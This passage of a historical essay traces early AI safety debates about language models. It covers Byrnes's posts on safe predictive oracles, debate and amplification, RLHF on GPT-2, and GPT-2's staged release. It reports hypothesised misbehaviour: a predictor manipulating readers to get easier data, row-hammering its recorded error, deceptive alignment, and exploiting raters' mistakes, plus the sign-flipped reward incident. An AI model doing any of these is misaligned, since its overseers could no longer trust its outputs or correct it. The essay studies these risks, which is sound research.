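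Tallinn's "master" program needed only a few extra lines of code, which is a problem for the point about the employee. Byrnes himself said the barrier was probably not very high.

Commenters doubted the rule about pixels too. They argued that people can remain formally in charge while in practice doing whatever the machine recommends. They also argued that there is no clear boundary between general AI and narrower systems, so a company that profited from an upgrade would insist that its product was still permitted. Byrnes replied that he had only argued that one agreement would be easier to reach than another, and that this didn't matter if both were impossible.

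He also told a critic that he had assumed in the post that someone could build a safe oracle. In his other post that day, he described how they might do it.

### The proposal

In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes dropped the requirement that the system know nothing about itself. He had come to think the requirement was unnecessary and might make the system worse at modelling the world, since it is useful to know how one came to believe something.

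The new plan was to train a system only by prediction. In LeCun's analogy, this meant all cake, with no icing or cherry. Byrnes considered it plausible but far from certain that general AI would be built this way. Training would produce a world model, an internal representation of how things work that is good enough to fill in missing data. For instance, to predict the next few seconds of a film of a falling rock, a system has to represent the fact that the rock will stop at the ground. Engineers would then have the separate job of building a way to query the world model.

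Byrnes gave several reasons for thinking self-supervised learning safer than reinforcement learning (RL). An RL system learns to act on the world, and training optimises its knowledge and its actions together. Self-supervised training doesn't optimise the answers people later get from the system.

RL also needs a reward for good answers, but people most want answers to questions whose answers they don't know. The people giving the rewards will make mistakes, and the system might learn to exploit those mistakes or to make self-fulfilling predictions. Self-supervised learning has a much simpler target, such as a hidden word in a document.

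Finally, a system that learned from human writing would pick up human language and concepts, and a good idea of what people normally do. Byrnes imagined asking it how a person would be most likely to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease if there were no general AI. The answer should work and be something people would recognise as a cure. A superhuman biologist with alien motives might instead find a loophole in the definition of "cure".

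He thought the system would be safe under four constraints:

1. It only answers questions.
2. People ask only about worlds without general AI, such as how someone might design a better solar cell in such a world. The system then has no reason to consider the effects of its own answer, much as in Armstrong's counterfactual oracle.
3. The developers fix the training data, and the order in which the system sees it, before training begins. Afterwards they lock the model, so it learns nothing from the questions. It can't ask for more data or run other software.
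4. The developers don't build a new connection into the model. They put a wrapper around what it can already do, which is predict missing data.

He used "safe" to mean only that the system would not use its world model to plan towards effects in the real world. He called such planning the worst thing that could go wrong, but not the only thing. He suspected that some of the constraints were stricter than necessary and that he had forgotten others.

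### Would it know anything new?

A commenter doubted that such a system would be useful. The commenter argued that if a future "GPT-3" were trained on medical textbooks and asked to cure Alzheimer's, it would repeat what people had said about curing the disease. Finding an unknown cure would take a long search through many logical steps.

Byrnes expected future systems to search. He also saw no reason why training on human text should limit a system to human knowledge. For example, a system might have to predict the hidden last word of a sentence in a journal article that describes how a treated cell looked under the microscope. Because the cell's behaviour determined that word, the system can keep improving its guess by learning more biology, even after it understands the subject better than any human.

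The commenter accepted that training could push a system past human understanding, but thought it would still use that understanding to predict text. If people write unreliably about a subject, the system would learn to be unreliable too. Byrnes suggested putting a special marker in the 50 most insightful journal articles and then in the question, so that the system might learn to associate the marker with deep and accurate writing. He called getting such knowledge out of a predictor a hard, open problem.

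The commenter also noticed that the plan's usefulness conflicted with one of its safety advantages. A system that predicts what people would write is unlikely to suggest curing a disease by killing everyone. But it loses much of that protection if it searches deeply for anything that eliminates the disease, because the search may turn up something no person would have considered. Byrnes answered that people could ask the system follow-up questions about side effects. This would help only if the system's answers were honest.

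### Why it would not look for easier data

Byrnes expected readers to object that a system that wants to predict its data accurately might threaten people, or hack its own computer, until it gets files containing only zeros.

He answered that each gradient descent update only changes the model so that it would have predicted the last piece of data better, regardless of how that prediction might have affected later data. If the model happened to develop a tendency to seek easy files, later updates would be as likely to remove it as to keep it.

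The argument depends on the third constraint, because a threat can't get the model an easier file if the developers have chosen the data and their order in advance.

Byrnes expected the system to exploit any clue it could find. If its computer took slightly longer to read a 1 than a 0, and the system could measure the delay, it would use the delay to predict the data. He thought ordinary computer security could deal with that.

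### Doubts within two weeks

On 20 August, thirteen days later, Byrnes published *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*. He also added a note to the earlier post saying he was less confident in its argument about easier data.

The new post was about interactive environments, in which a system's outputs influence what it sees next. Byrnes thought people would create them deliberately. For example, they might ask a system to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is", then train it on journal articles about the material it named so that it could answer more detailed questions. This is a sensible way to use an oracle, but it breaks his third constraint.

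Suppose the system is choosing between the answers "pyrite" and "hematite", and has learned that articles about its answer will follow. Articles on pyrite tend to be strange and confusing, while those on hematite are clear. Byrnes worried that the system would consider each answer together with the articles that would follow it, and choose the more coherent combination. It would then say "hematite" partly because of what that answer would cause.

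Whether this happens depends on how the system compares the stories. As a made-up example, suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "pyrite" being the right word and 0.4 to "hematite". It predicts one of 500 equally likely articles after "pyrite" and one of 10 after "hematite".

| How the system chooses | Pyrite | Hematite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws the word by its own probability | 0.60 | 0.40 | Usually pyrite |
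| Picks the single likeliest combination of word and article | 0.60 ÷ 500 = 0.0012 | 0.40 ÷ 10 = 0.04 | Hematite |
| Multiplies by how sensible the article seems (0.1 and 0.5) | 0.06 | 0.20 | Hematite |

The commenter interstice pointed out that the method in the last row is illogical. If an article on pyrite is certain to follow the answer "pyrite", the article's strangeness is not evidence against that answer. Byrnes agreed but noted that people make the same mistake when they reject a claim because it has a bizarre consequence. He expected AI systems to rely on imperfect rules of thumb too.

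interstice compared the problem to a known weakness of text generators that look for the single likeliest passage, and gave the method in the top row as the remedy. Existing language models already assigned a consistent set of probabilities to whole passages, one word at a time, and developers could simply draw from those.

Byrnes also thought an interactive environment might arise by accident. Suppose the system has to complete "Today, the EU passed a law". It could continue with corn subsidies, or it could write that it is trapped inside a GPU (the kind of chip that runs neural networks) and needs to see zeros. The second continuation almost certainly doesn't match the document. But if the system believes that someone is watching and will respond, it may expect a long run of easy-to-predict zeros to follow.

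### The reply that training would correct this

interstice's answer to the GPU example was that training would correct it. If the document says "corn", training makes "corn" likelier and the plea for help less likely, even if the plea would have made later predictions easier. Byrnes objected that a system also learns abstract patterns, such as a new kind of context in which different words are likely. interstice replied that training would discourage any abstraction that led to a worse prediction of the next word.

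Byrnes had made nearly the same argument two weeks earlier and still sympathised with it. He now worried that manipulation could appear as a side effect of habits that training does reward. A good predictor looks for patterns everywhere, perhaps including in its own processing. It also infers the wider context. For example, a television viewer who realises that a commercial break is starting can better predict the next image, and has also implicitly predicted the next few minutes. Byrnes feared that a system with both habits would eventually form beliefs about its own situation, and that those beliefs would affect its choice of words.

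Another commenter doubted that a system which only predicts the next word from the previous ones would look ahead at all, since it has no information about the future. A system that fills in blanks, as BERT does, might have more reason to. But Byrnes had already given a reason why even a next-word predictor might look ahead. After "I bought", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word after that. Someone later based a test of GPT-3 on this example and reported that the model probably does look ahead. However, a model that looks ahead in this way is only guessing what the author was going to write and has no need to influence it.

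The two sides were partly talking about different kinds of training:

| Set-up | What the arguments support |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent on a fixed set of documents | Byrnes's original argument and interstice's reply both apply. Training does not reward manipulation, though it might still occur as a side effect. |
| The system's answers determine what it reads next | Byrnes's worry is strongest here. interstice's reply applies only where there is a correct word to compare with the answer. |
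| Trial and error, scored by accuracy over a long period | Neither defence applies. Training can reward manipulation directly. |

The solar cell question belongs in the middle row. No document contains the right answer, so no update corrects the word "hematite", and the system learns only from the articles that follow. For this example, interstice had to rely on sampling words according to their probabilities, which removes the bias if those probabilities are consistent.

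Byrnes proposed several remedies, such as resetting the model between its answer and the articles that follow. He thought at least one of them would work where people had created the interaction deliberately. He worried more that a knowledgeable system might work out by reasoning alone that it was an AI, that people probably read its outputs, and that a plea might therefore succeed. He had no good way to prevent this. Training in a sealed bunker would stop any attempt from doing harm, but someone would still have to check the finished model for traps.

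interstice's reply was the better description of the language models of 2019, as Byrnes partly acknowledged by moving his case towards future systems with unspecified rules of thumb. His worry was really about what developers might do next. Letting a model's outputs influence its later training is an obvious way to make it more useful, and it removes the condition on which his first argument depended.

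### Optimism and the call for more research

Byrnes was more hopeful about predictors than almost anyone in the oracle debates, yet he ended *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* by saying that the subject was neglected, that he hoped he wasn't the only person working on it, and that there was far more to do than he could manage alone. His case is evidence against the idea that this kind of hope led people to ignore language models.

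His list of open questions covered which training data might be dangerous, whether a little RL could safely be added at the end, and how performance would change with scale. He also asked whether experiments on GPT-2 or other language models could answer any of these questions. In the later post he set readers a "homework problem", asking them to find out whether and under what conditions Transformer language models make manipulative predictions, and to prove it by experiment. He didn't know the answer and hoped somebody would try.

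A commenter agreed that the topic was neglected. They thought self-supervised learning was much more likely than RL to produce general AI, and probably better for safety, but they were trying to think of ways it could go wrong. The main one they had thought of so far was "daemons", an older name for inner optimisers. Byrnes suggested that they compare lists of possible failures, and he later developed the first item on his own list into the post on manipulative predictions.

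At least two people believed both that predictors were relatively safe and that they deserved more study. Byrnes had a reason to connect the two beliefs, because he wanted to build an oracle around such a system and needed to know that it would not manipulate anyone. This is good evidence that people could be optimistic about predictors without neglecting them, but we can't infer much from it about how common his attitude was, since people who thought predictors too safe to bother with had no reason to join a discussion about their dangers. The posts also call for experiments but don't report any.

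### The reassessment of 2021

Byrnes later wrote that his enthusiasm had lasted a month or two. In *Solving the whole AGI control problem, version 0.0001* (April 2021), he explained that it ended because he no longer believed a system trained only by prediction would be capable enough.

Byrnes thought GPT-3 produced answers the way some answers simply come to a person's mind. A harder problem has to be broken into parts, and a person working on it tries several approaches and abandons most of them. Byrnes compared this to learning a video game, where each move opens up many others and the player often finds out only at the end whether an early move was good. He thought the only reliable way to learn such a skill was reinforcement learning, which means trying different things and finding out what works.

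This also undermined his defence of oracles. He had wanted an oracle that could help people design safe AI, or one good enough that they could plausibly agree never to build anything more powerful. A weak oracle could serve neither purpose. He wasn't certain, and mentioned that someone had recently tried to persuade him to favour pure prediction again, which left him mostly confused.

By then Byrnes pictured general AI differently, as an agent with a predictor as one of its parts. In *My AGI Threat Model*, he described a world model that learns by prediction, a value function that learns from rewards which outcomes are desirable, and a planner that uses both to decide what to do. He thought the human brain worked in roughly this way.

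He returned to the safety of that part in June 2021 in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, where he made his old argument more precise. He pointed out that GPT-3's training isn't really prediction, because the next word is hidden from the model but was written years ago, so no guess can change it. He called this "postdiction". True predictive learning would be more like guessing at 8:00 when a train will arrive, finding out at 9:15, and then correcting the reasoning used at 8:00. The guess could have affected the result only in this second kind of learning.

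He also explained why the method of calculating the update matters. Some programs can flip bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring bits, a trick known as row-hammering. If a network happened to do this in a way that lowered its recorded error, the number in memory, F(θ), would differ from the error the program is supposed to calculate, f(θ), where θ is the network's parameters. Standard training calculates the slope of f from the program's formulas, so it doesn't tend to improve the trick. A method that changes each parameter slightly, runs the program again and keeps the changes that lower F would improve it.

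In 2019 Byrnes wanted an "iron-clad guarantee" against manipulation, which even an occasional reasoning error would undermine. By 2021 the worry about pyrite and hematite seemed minor to him, because he saw such an error as one of many that a learning system makes early on and gradually corrects.

In the comments, Evan Hubinger objected that Byrnes had not ruled out deceptive alignment. He argued that training might produce a network with its own aims, even if nothing rewarded those aims, because such a network was the simplest one that predicted well. Byrnes answered that predicting text doesn't require planning in the real world, so a network that couldn't plan should be simpler and just as accurate. But he acknowledged that a predictor might gain the ability to plan as a by-product of abilities it needs anyway, such as modelling the world and searching for good strategies. Hubinger said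 that this was basically his view, though neither of them had evidence to settle the point.

Byrnes ended up slightly optimistic about the predictor, and called writing the post "an annoying tangent" from the problem of giving the whole agent safe goals. So by 2021 he was working on other problems partly because he thought prediction was fairly safe. But he was comparing it with a kind of agent that he expected to be dangerous by default, and he had first left the subject because he doubted that predictors could be very capable.

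## What safety researchers did with language models before 2020

In August 2019 Byrnes asked his readers to test whether language models make manipulative predictions. Safety researchers at OpenAI were already experimenting on GPT-2. Some studied misuse, the harm people could do with the text it wrote, and others used it to try out ways of training AI on human judgements. Neither group studied the danger Byrnes had in mind, that the predictor itself might deceive or manipulate people.

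### Debate and amplification

The work on human judgements began with the problem that people can't easily reward a system for good answers if it knows more than they do. In 2018 OpenAI researchers proposed two solutions, debate and iterated amplification. They hoped both would eventually work on hard questions in ordinary language, but tested them on handwritten digits and mathematical puzzles.

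Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described debate as a game in which two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system only for winning. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy, because refuting a lie should be easier than defending one.

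In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to know who is right about the last point in dispute, not everything about both places.

Debate could also settle questions that are too big for the judge to check. Suppose a system states how many primes there are up to about a million. It must also give a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the system's opponent identifies that half. The system then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test.

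In theory, perfect debaters could resolve any question in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single system's answer can resolve questions in NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Irving and colleagues treated this comparison as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms.

"AI safety via debate" (2018) said that the "eventual goal is natural language debate" but that dialogue programs were still far worse than people, so its experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw nothing at first. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They had to show each pixel as it was but could choose pixels that were misleading.

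| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | With debate, if any wrong digit counts as a win for the liar | With debate, if the liar must name its digit in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate clearly helped the judge, especially when the liar had to stick to one story. But the debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move. They used no language and had not learned anything. The team also built a website where two people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. These informal games used language but involved no AI, and the honest player usually won.

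Research on debate moved slowly towards language. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions one follow-up, which used debate to train an image classifier. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes debates that OpenAI researchers held between people in 2020, mostly on counterintuitive physics questions. The researchers found that a dishonest debater could make an argument so long and complicated that the honest one had no short reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts that problem and reports training language models to debate.

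Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, which builds hard answers out of easier ones:

1. A person receives a hard question and breaks it into simpler ones.
2. Copies of an AI system answer the simpler questions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. The system learns to predict the combined answer, and the process repeats.

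At first the system answers at random, so the person can handle only the easiest questions. Once the system has learned those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones.

The experiments used five kinds of puzzle. In one, the system had to find the distance between two points in a 64-point network. In another, it had to work out where an item ends up after as many as 64 rounds of the same shuffle. A short program took the place of the person who would split up the questions. For example, the program could split a question about 16 rounds of shuffling into one about 8 rounds and then one about 8 more. The system learned the puzzles almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

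Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that this gave no evidence about whether people could split up real problems in the same way. They also said that imitating the person on realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model. Google released the language model BERT that month.

The system that solved the puzzles was a Transformer that learned by predicting answers. Its own answers helped produce the ones it later had to predict, so it was not a pure predictor trained on a fixed dataset. Byrnes worried in 2019 about this kind of loop, but this system worked on puzzles about shuffling and had nobody to manipulate.

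### Training GPT-2 on human preferences

In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, including Christiano, Irving and Amodei, applied learning from human judgements to a real language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They argued that people express complicated values in language, and that debate and amplification would need systems that could communicate in language. They doubted that existing language models were ready for either method in full.

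"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) describes using human comparisons of model outputs to train a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the largest. The model was trained to continue passages from books in a cheerful style or with vivid physical description, and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. People now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

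For each passage, GPT-2 wrote four continuations and a paid worker picked the best. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the worker's choice. It scored each continuation and used softmax to turn the scores into probabilities, as GPT-2 does with possible next words.

Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to write text with high scores. Pursuing the score alone ruined the writing, and one version produced strings such as "easily easily easily". To prevent this, the team subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

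R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here ρ is the probability the original GPT-2 assigns to a continuation, π is the probability the adjusted version assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For news summaries β was 0.1, so if training had made a summary a thousand times more likely, the logarithm would be 6.9 and the penalty 0.69.

The ideal model under this rule multiplies each original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives a dull ending a probability of 0.9 and a cheerful one 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. The cheerful ending's probability rises to 0.45 when β is 1, and to 0.86 when β is 0.5. The adjusted model still uses what it learned by prediction, but it is no longer a pure predictor, because rewards also influence what it writes.

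For the two style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough. Workers preferred the adjusted model's text to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. The summaries took 60,000 comparisons, and the results were stranger. The table shows how often workers preferred the adjusted model's summary to each alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
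| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model did better than human writers but worse than the opening of the article, because it had learned mainly to copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. It copied selectively, usually skipping greetings and other preliminaries.

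Copying did keep the summaries truthful. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model, 29 of the adjusted model's were accurate, compared with 6 of the original's. The instructions told workers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues thought this only partly explained the result, since it didn't show why workers preferred copied sentences to good human summaries. They suspected that some workers looked for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy.

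A month earlier, Byrnes had warned that a system trained by reinforcement learning might exploit the mistakes of the people rewarding it, and this was a mild example in a real language model. The judgements were also noisy. Two researchers picked the same best option out of four about 60% of the time, and a researcher and a worker agreed only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices.

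The worst failure came from a coding error that reversed the sign of the reward, so that training rewarded the text people liked least. This alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the penalty, which kept the text fluent. The instructions told workers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the passage it was continuing was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving workers a way to stop a run, like the cord Toyota's factory workers pull to halt the production line.

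The incident shows how easily developers can give a capable predictor a harmful aim, even while trying to make it safer. The harmful aim in this case came from the reversed reward, so the incident does not show that next-word predictors are dangerous by themselves.

Some people doubt that this work should count as safety research. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues in *What just happened?* that the engineering soon lost its connection with the theory behind debate and amplification. In his view, the papers that applied RLHF to language models looked much like what someone who only wanted more capable AI would have written. Ziegler and colleagues had said they thought the work was important for both capability and safety. The copying result and the reversed reward are useful safety evidence whatever the motive, but Ngo's objection matters if safety research is defined by why people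 did it.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's work on misuse began with the announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019. Besides fake news, the company feared that people would use the model to impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released the model in four sizes over nine months:

- February: 124 million parameters
- May: 355 million
- August: 774 million
- November: 1.5 billion

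In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explained that the delays let researchers study each version before the next came out. They also hoped the public would use the time to become more suspicious of what it read.

OpenAI divided potential attackers into unskilled people, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as those working for states. It then monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by mid-May 2019. OpenAI found no direct misuse in public forums. This was weak evidence about states, which are much harder to observe, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with language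 models.

Four outside partners also studied GPT-2. Cornell University tested how easily disinformation generated by the model fooled people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon examined its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could detect its output.

Holding back the model did not stop others from reproducing it. A student in Munich did so but decided not to publish the result after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University released a similar model, partly to prove that it was possible. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the staged release was controversial but that some people continued to recommend the approach.

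OpenAI treated a next-word predictor as potentially harmful, but the dangers it studied came from people using or reading the model's text. Solaiman and colleagues devoted chapters to beneficial uses, misuse, detection and bias, but none to whether the model might develop aims of its own.

### How much work each concern received

Even a rough comparison shows how unevenly researchers divided their effort:

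| Concern | Main work before 2020 | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of generated text | The staged release of GPT-2, with four partner studies | Forum monitoring and tests of readers, bias and detection |
| Learning from human feedback | Ziegler and colleagues; debate and amplification as longer-term plans | Experiments on four tasks |
| The predictor itself | Byrnes's posts, Krueger's post on imitation, the exchanges about Predict-O-Matic | Arguments only |

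Solaiman and colleagues' report has 15 authors from several institutions, and Ziegler and colleagues' paper has 8, all from OpenAI, while Byrnes wrote his posts alone.

The table leaves out a few related projects. GROVER's developers also released their text generator gradually and studied how people might misuse it. Ziegler and colleagues cited a 2019 experiment by Ethan Perez and others in which debaters argued for answers by quoting from a passage. The method helped a question-answering system handle unfamiliar cases, and was closer to debate in language than the MNIST game was. Including these projects would increase the imbalance, because they also concerned misuse or human judgement.

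### Counting the research

None of the usual surveys of the field gives the share of safety research that dealt with language models.

Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a public database from 2020, collected research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. They included only work that addressed this problem in substance, was motivated by it, and was written for researchers. They left out work that people would probably have done without any concern about transformative AI.

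They aimed to cover nearly all formal research from safety-focused organisations, and found about 360 items for 2016 to 2020, including 73 technical papers from 2019. The 2019 figure rises to 92 with papers from other organisations, which they covered less completely. The database has only two categories, "technical" and "meta" (which covers subjects such as forecasting and policy), so it has no category for language models.

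Anyone could download the list and classify the 73 papers by hand, but the share would depend heavily on the rules:

- Ziegler and colleagues' paper belongs only if OpenAI would probably not have written it without safety concerns, which is roughly what Ngo disputes.
- Solaiman and colleagues' report is largely about release policy, so it would probably fall under "meta" and not count among the 73.
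- Byrnes's posts would not count either, because Riedel and Deibel left blog posts out of their analysis. They described their coverage of posts as haphazard.

So a count based on the most reliable part of the database would miss most of the writing about risks from the predictor itself. With only 73 papers, each one also changes the result by 1.4 percentage points, and a few disputed cases could double or halve it.

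Other surveys are less helpful. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises an analysis by Kirchner and colleagues that sorted writing on alignment into five clusters. One of these, "tool alignment", covers language models, image classifiers, interpretability and other work on systems that are not agents. The summary doesn't give the cluster's share of the writing, and that figure would overstate the share for language models anyway. *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, by Larks, continued a yearly series that assessed research organisations for potential donors, which doesn't require sorting their work by the kind of AI it concerned.

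Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* gives some idea of what a well-read safety researcher noticed, since Shah chose from about 500 articles and linked to more than 300. The long version runs to about 8,300 words. By a hand count, six of the sentences and list items in its main text contain "natural language", "language model", "GPT" or "self-supervised".

Two of the six passages are about giving AI systems instructions in ordinary language. The other four total about 75 words, just under 1% of the text. Two of those mention GPT-2 in discussing how fast AI was advancing, and one is about learning people's preferences for text. Only one is about a risk from the predictor, a parenthetical remark that self-confirming predictions affect self-supervised learning as well as oracles. None mentions misuse.

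Anyone can repeat this count, but it measures space in one review, not research effort. Shah favoured conceptual work and gave many articles a single sentence or less. The search also misses relevant work described in other terms, such as the use of debate for question answering. We can reasonably conclude that language models were marginal in Shah's view of the field, but not that 1% of safety research was about them.

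One commenter on the review was surprised that alignment researchers paid so little attention to supervised learning, since it was the most common way of teaching AI systems what people value. That complaint was about learning from human labels, which is closer to Ziegler and colleagues' experiments than to Byrnes's worry.

Even an accurate figure for the share of safety research about language models would not prove neglect without some standard for what share was reasonable at the time. Shah's review provides a rough one, since it also lists ten advances in AI that he found interesting. Six came under reinforcement learning, including programs that excelled at StarCraft and Dota, and only one was about language models. If safety researchers had divided their time in the same proportions, about 7 of the 73 technical papers from 2019 would have been about language models. But this standard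 reflects how impressive the results looked, and there were other reasons to study language models more or less. Someone could argue for more work because so few people were studying them, or for less because GPT-2 was too weak to show the failures that people feared.

OpenAI's caution about misuse also limited other researchers. Those without an agreement with the company could download only the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 until May 2019 and could not get the full model until November. They could have run Byrnes's experiment on a smaller version or on BERT, but anyone who expected manipulation to appear only in the most capable models had less than two months before 2020 to look for it in the full GPT-2.

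## Why language models received little attention: testimony and rival explanations

We can't learn why researchers chose their projects by counting papers. The best evidence would be reasons they wrote down at the time, but people seldom explain why they are not working on something. Most of the explanations come from 2021 or later, when the people giving them already knew how important language models had become.

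### A judgement from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* contains the closest thing to an early statement that language systems were harmless. Amodei and colleagues described three trends that made research on accidents more urgent: the promise of RL, the move towards more complex agents and environments, and the growing autonomy of AI systems. On autonomy, they wrote that systems that only give people recommendations, such as speech systems, typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", while a machine that runs an industrial process can do damage that people may be unable to correct.

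"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its main example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it. It might throw away someone's phone along with the sweet wrappers, or put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting with ways to mop. These are all failures of a machine that acts on the world, and the paper says that some of its research problems make sense only for reinforcement learning.

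The remark about speech systems is weaker evidence of neglect than it first appears, because it is about what a system can do, not how it learned. By this reasoning, a robot would be dangerous even if a pure predictor steered it, and a speech system would be fairly safe even if it were trained with rewards. The remark was also about the systems of 2016, and Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, were running experiments on GPT-2 three years later.

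In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind observed that most work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) had assumed a "delegate agent", which acts on a person's behalf, often in the physical world. They wrote that systems that act only through text, in which they included GPT and GPT-2, had received comparatively little attention. They suggested that this was "perhaps due to a perception" that such systems could do little serious harm, and cited the remark in *Concrete Problems*.

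This is the most direct support from people in the field for the harmlessness explanation. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, had worked on language models at OpenAI. But it is a guess, as "perhaps" indicates, and it rests on one citation. Two of the other safety papers that Kenton and colleagues reviewed used gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares, and one of the two also used video games. Another paper in their review was about the dangers of dialogue systems, however, so language had not been completely ignored.

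Kenton and colleagues rejected the idea that language systems could do little harm, and discussed how such systems might deceive or manipulate people. They still considered these systems "arguably safer" than delegate agents, and gave this as a reason to study them first, since a more restricted system should be easier to control. The belief that language models were relatively safe could therefore justify either ignoring them or starting with them.

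### What OpenAI's safety researchers said in 2019

Irving (2019), in *Safety at OpenAI*, a set of slides dated 24 April, described the company's safety work two months after the announcement of GPT-2. It had four subteams:

- Reflection trained systems on people's answers to questions about what is good.
- Clarity tried to interpret what happens inside neural networks.
- Robustness studied what can go wrong even when the training objective is right, such as accidents during training.
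- Foresight studied how neural networks improve with scale.

The slides put natural language under capabilities, not safety. No subteam was specifically responsible for addressing the possibility that a next-word predictor might develop its own aims, although Clarity's work could have helped to detect them.

Irving allowed that a system that only answers questions could be harmful. In one slide, two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and one says that the other gave its answer only "because she's trying to take over the world". The judge asks for evidence. Irving proposed letting the accuser point to the malicious thought inside the other's network, which would combine debate with interpretability research, though he said the details were unclear. But the debaters in his proposal learn from rewards, so the slide doesn't show what he thought of a pure predictor.

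Christiano's best contemporary account of why he chose his research focus is in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded on 13 August 2019. AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely course of AI, asked why he was more optimistic than many of his colleagues. He said he focused on systems that learn by searching for a policy that works well in practice. He thought such learning would probably play a part in powerful AI, even if other techniques did too, and that work on it would share problems with work on the alternatives.

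The interview never mentions language models, although Christiano co-wrote the paper on training GPT-2 with human preferences that came out the following month. Someone doing that research could discuss AI safety at length without mentioning language models, so their absence from other texts and interviews is poor evidence that the writer or speaker was ignoring them.

Christiano also described evidence that might change his mind about the risks, such as seeing an AI system behave well to gain people's trust so that it could betray them later, despite modest efforts to prevent this, or learning how models behave in situations unlike their training. He told AI Impacts that such evidence would arrive "once we have more powerful AI systems". A researcher who agreed with him had good reason to think GPT-2 too weak for the most important tests, though Christiano was not talking about that model.

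### DeepMind's bet on embodied agents

Richard Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020. Years later, on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, he said that perhaps the most notable thing there was how little the company worked on language. He attributed this to its leaders' belief that intelligence requires "grounded, embodied data", the kind of experience an agent gets by moving around in a world. DeepMind did some language work, but mostly to steer agents in simulated environments.

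In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo describes two teams that Shane Legg founded at DeepMind. One worked on technical safety. The other, the AGI team, trained AI systems to control virtual bodies, on the theory that they might become intelligent the way animals did. For a while it was building a huge virtual world called Gaia, where agents would hunt and eat one another. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. Even safety researchers who were interested in language studied it inside a game. In 2019, Ngo and two colleagues on the safety team, Jan Leike and Miljan Martic, worked on training simulated characters to follow instructions in ordinary language.

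AlphaGo had encouraged this approach. If playing against itself had made a program superhuman at Go, agents that competed in richer worlds might acquire more general abilities. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also thought that language was of limited value without a connection to the physical world. Irving disagreed after he moved to DeepMind from OpenAI. He said that people have bodies and have already put much of what they learned from the world into words. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

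Ngo attributes DeepMind's choice to work on virtual animals rather than language models to a theory of how to make machines intelligent. Legg wrote in 2008 that a passive predictor did not seem dangerous in itself, and he was backing the research on virtual animals a decade later, which might seem to fit the neglect that critics describe. But DeepMind was passing over language models in its capability research too, and a belief that they were harmless would have been no reason to avoid them there.

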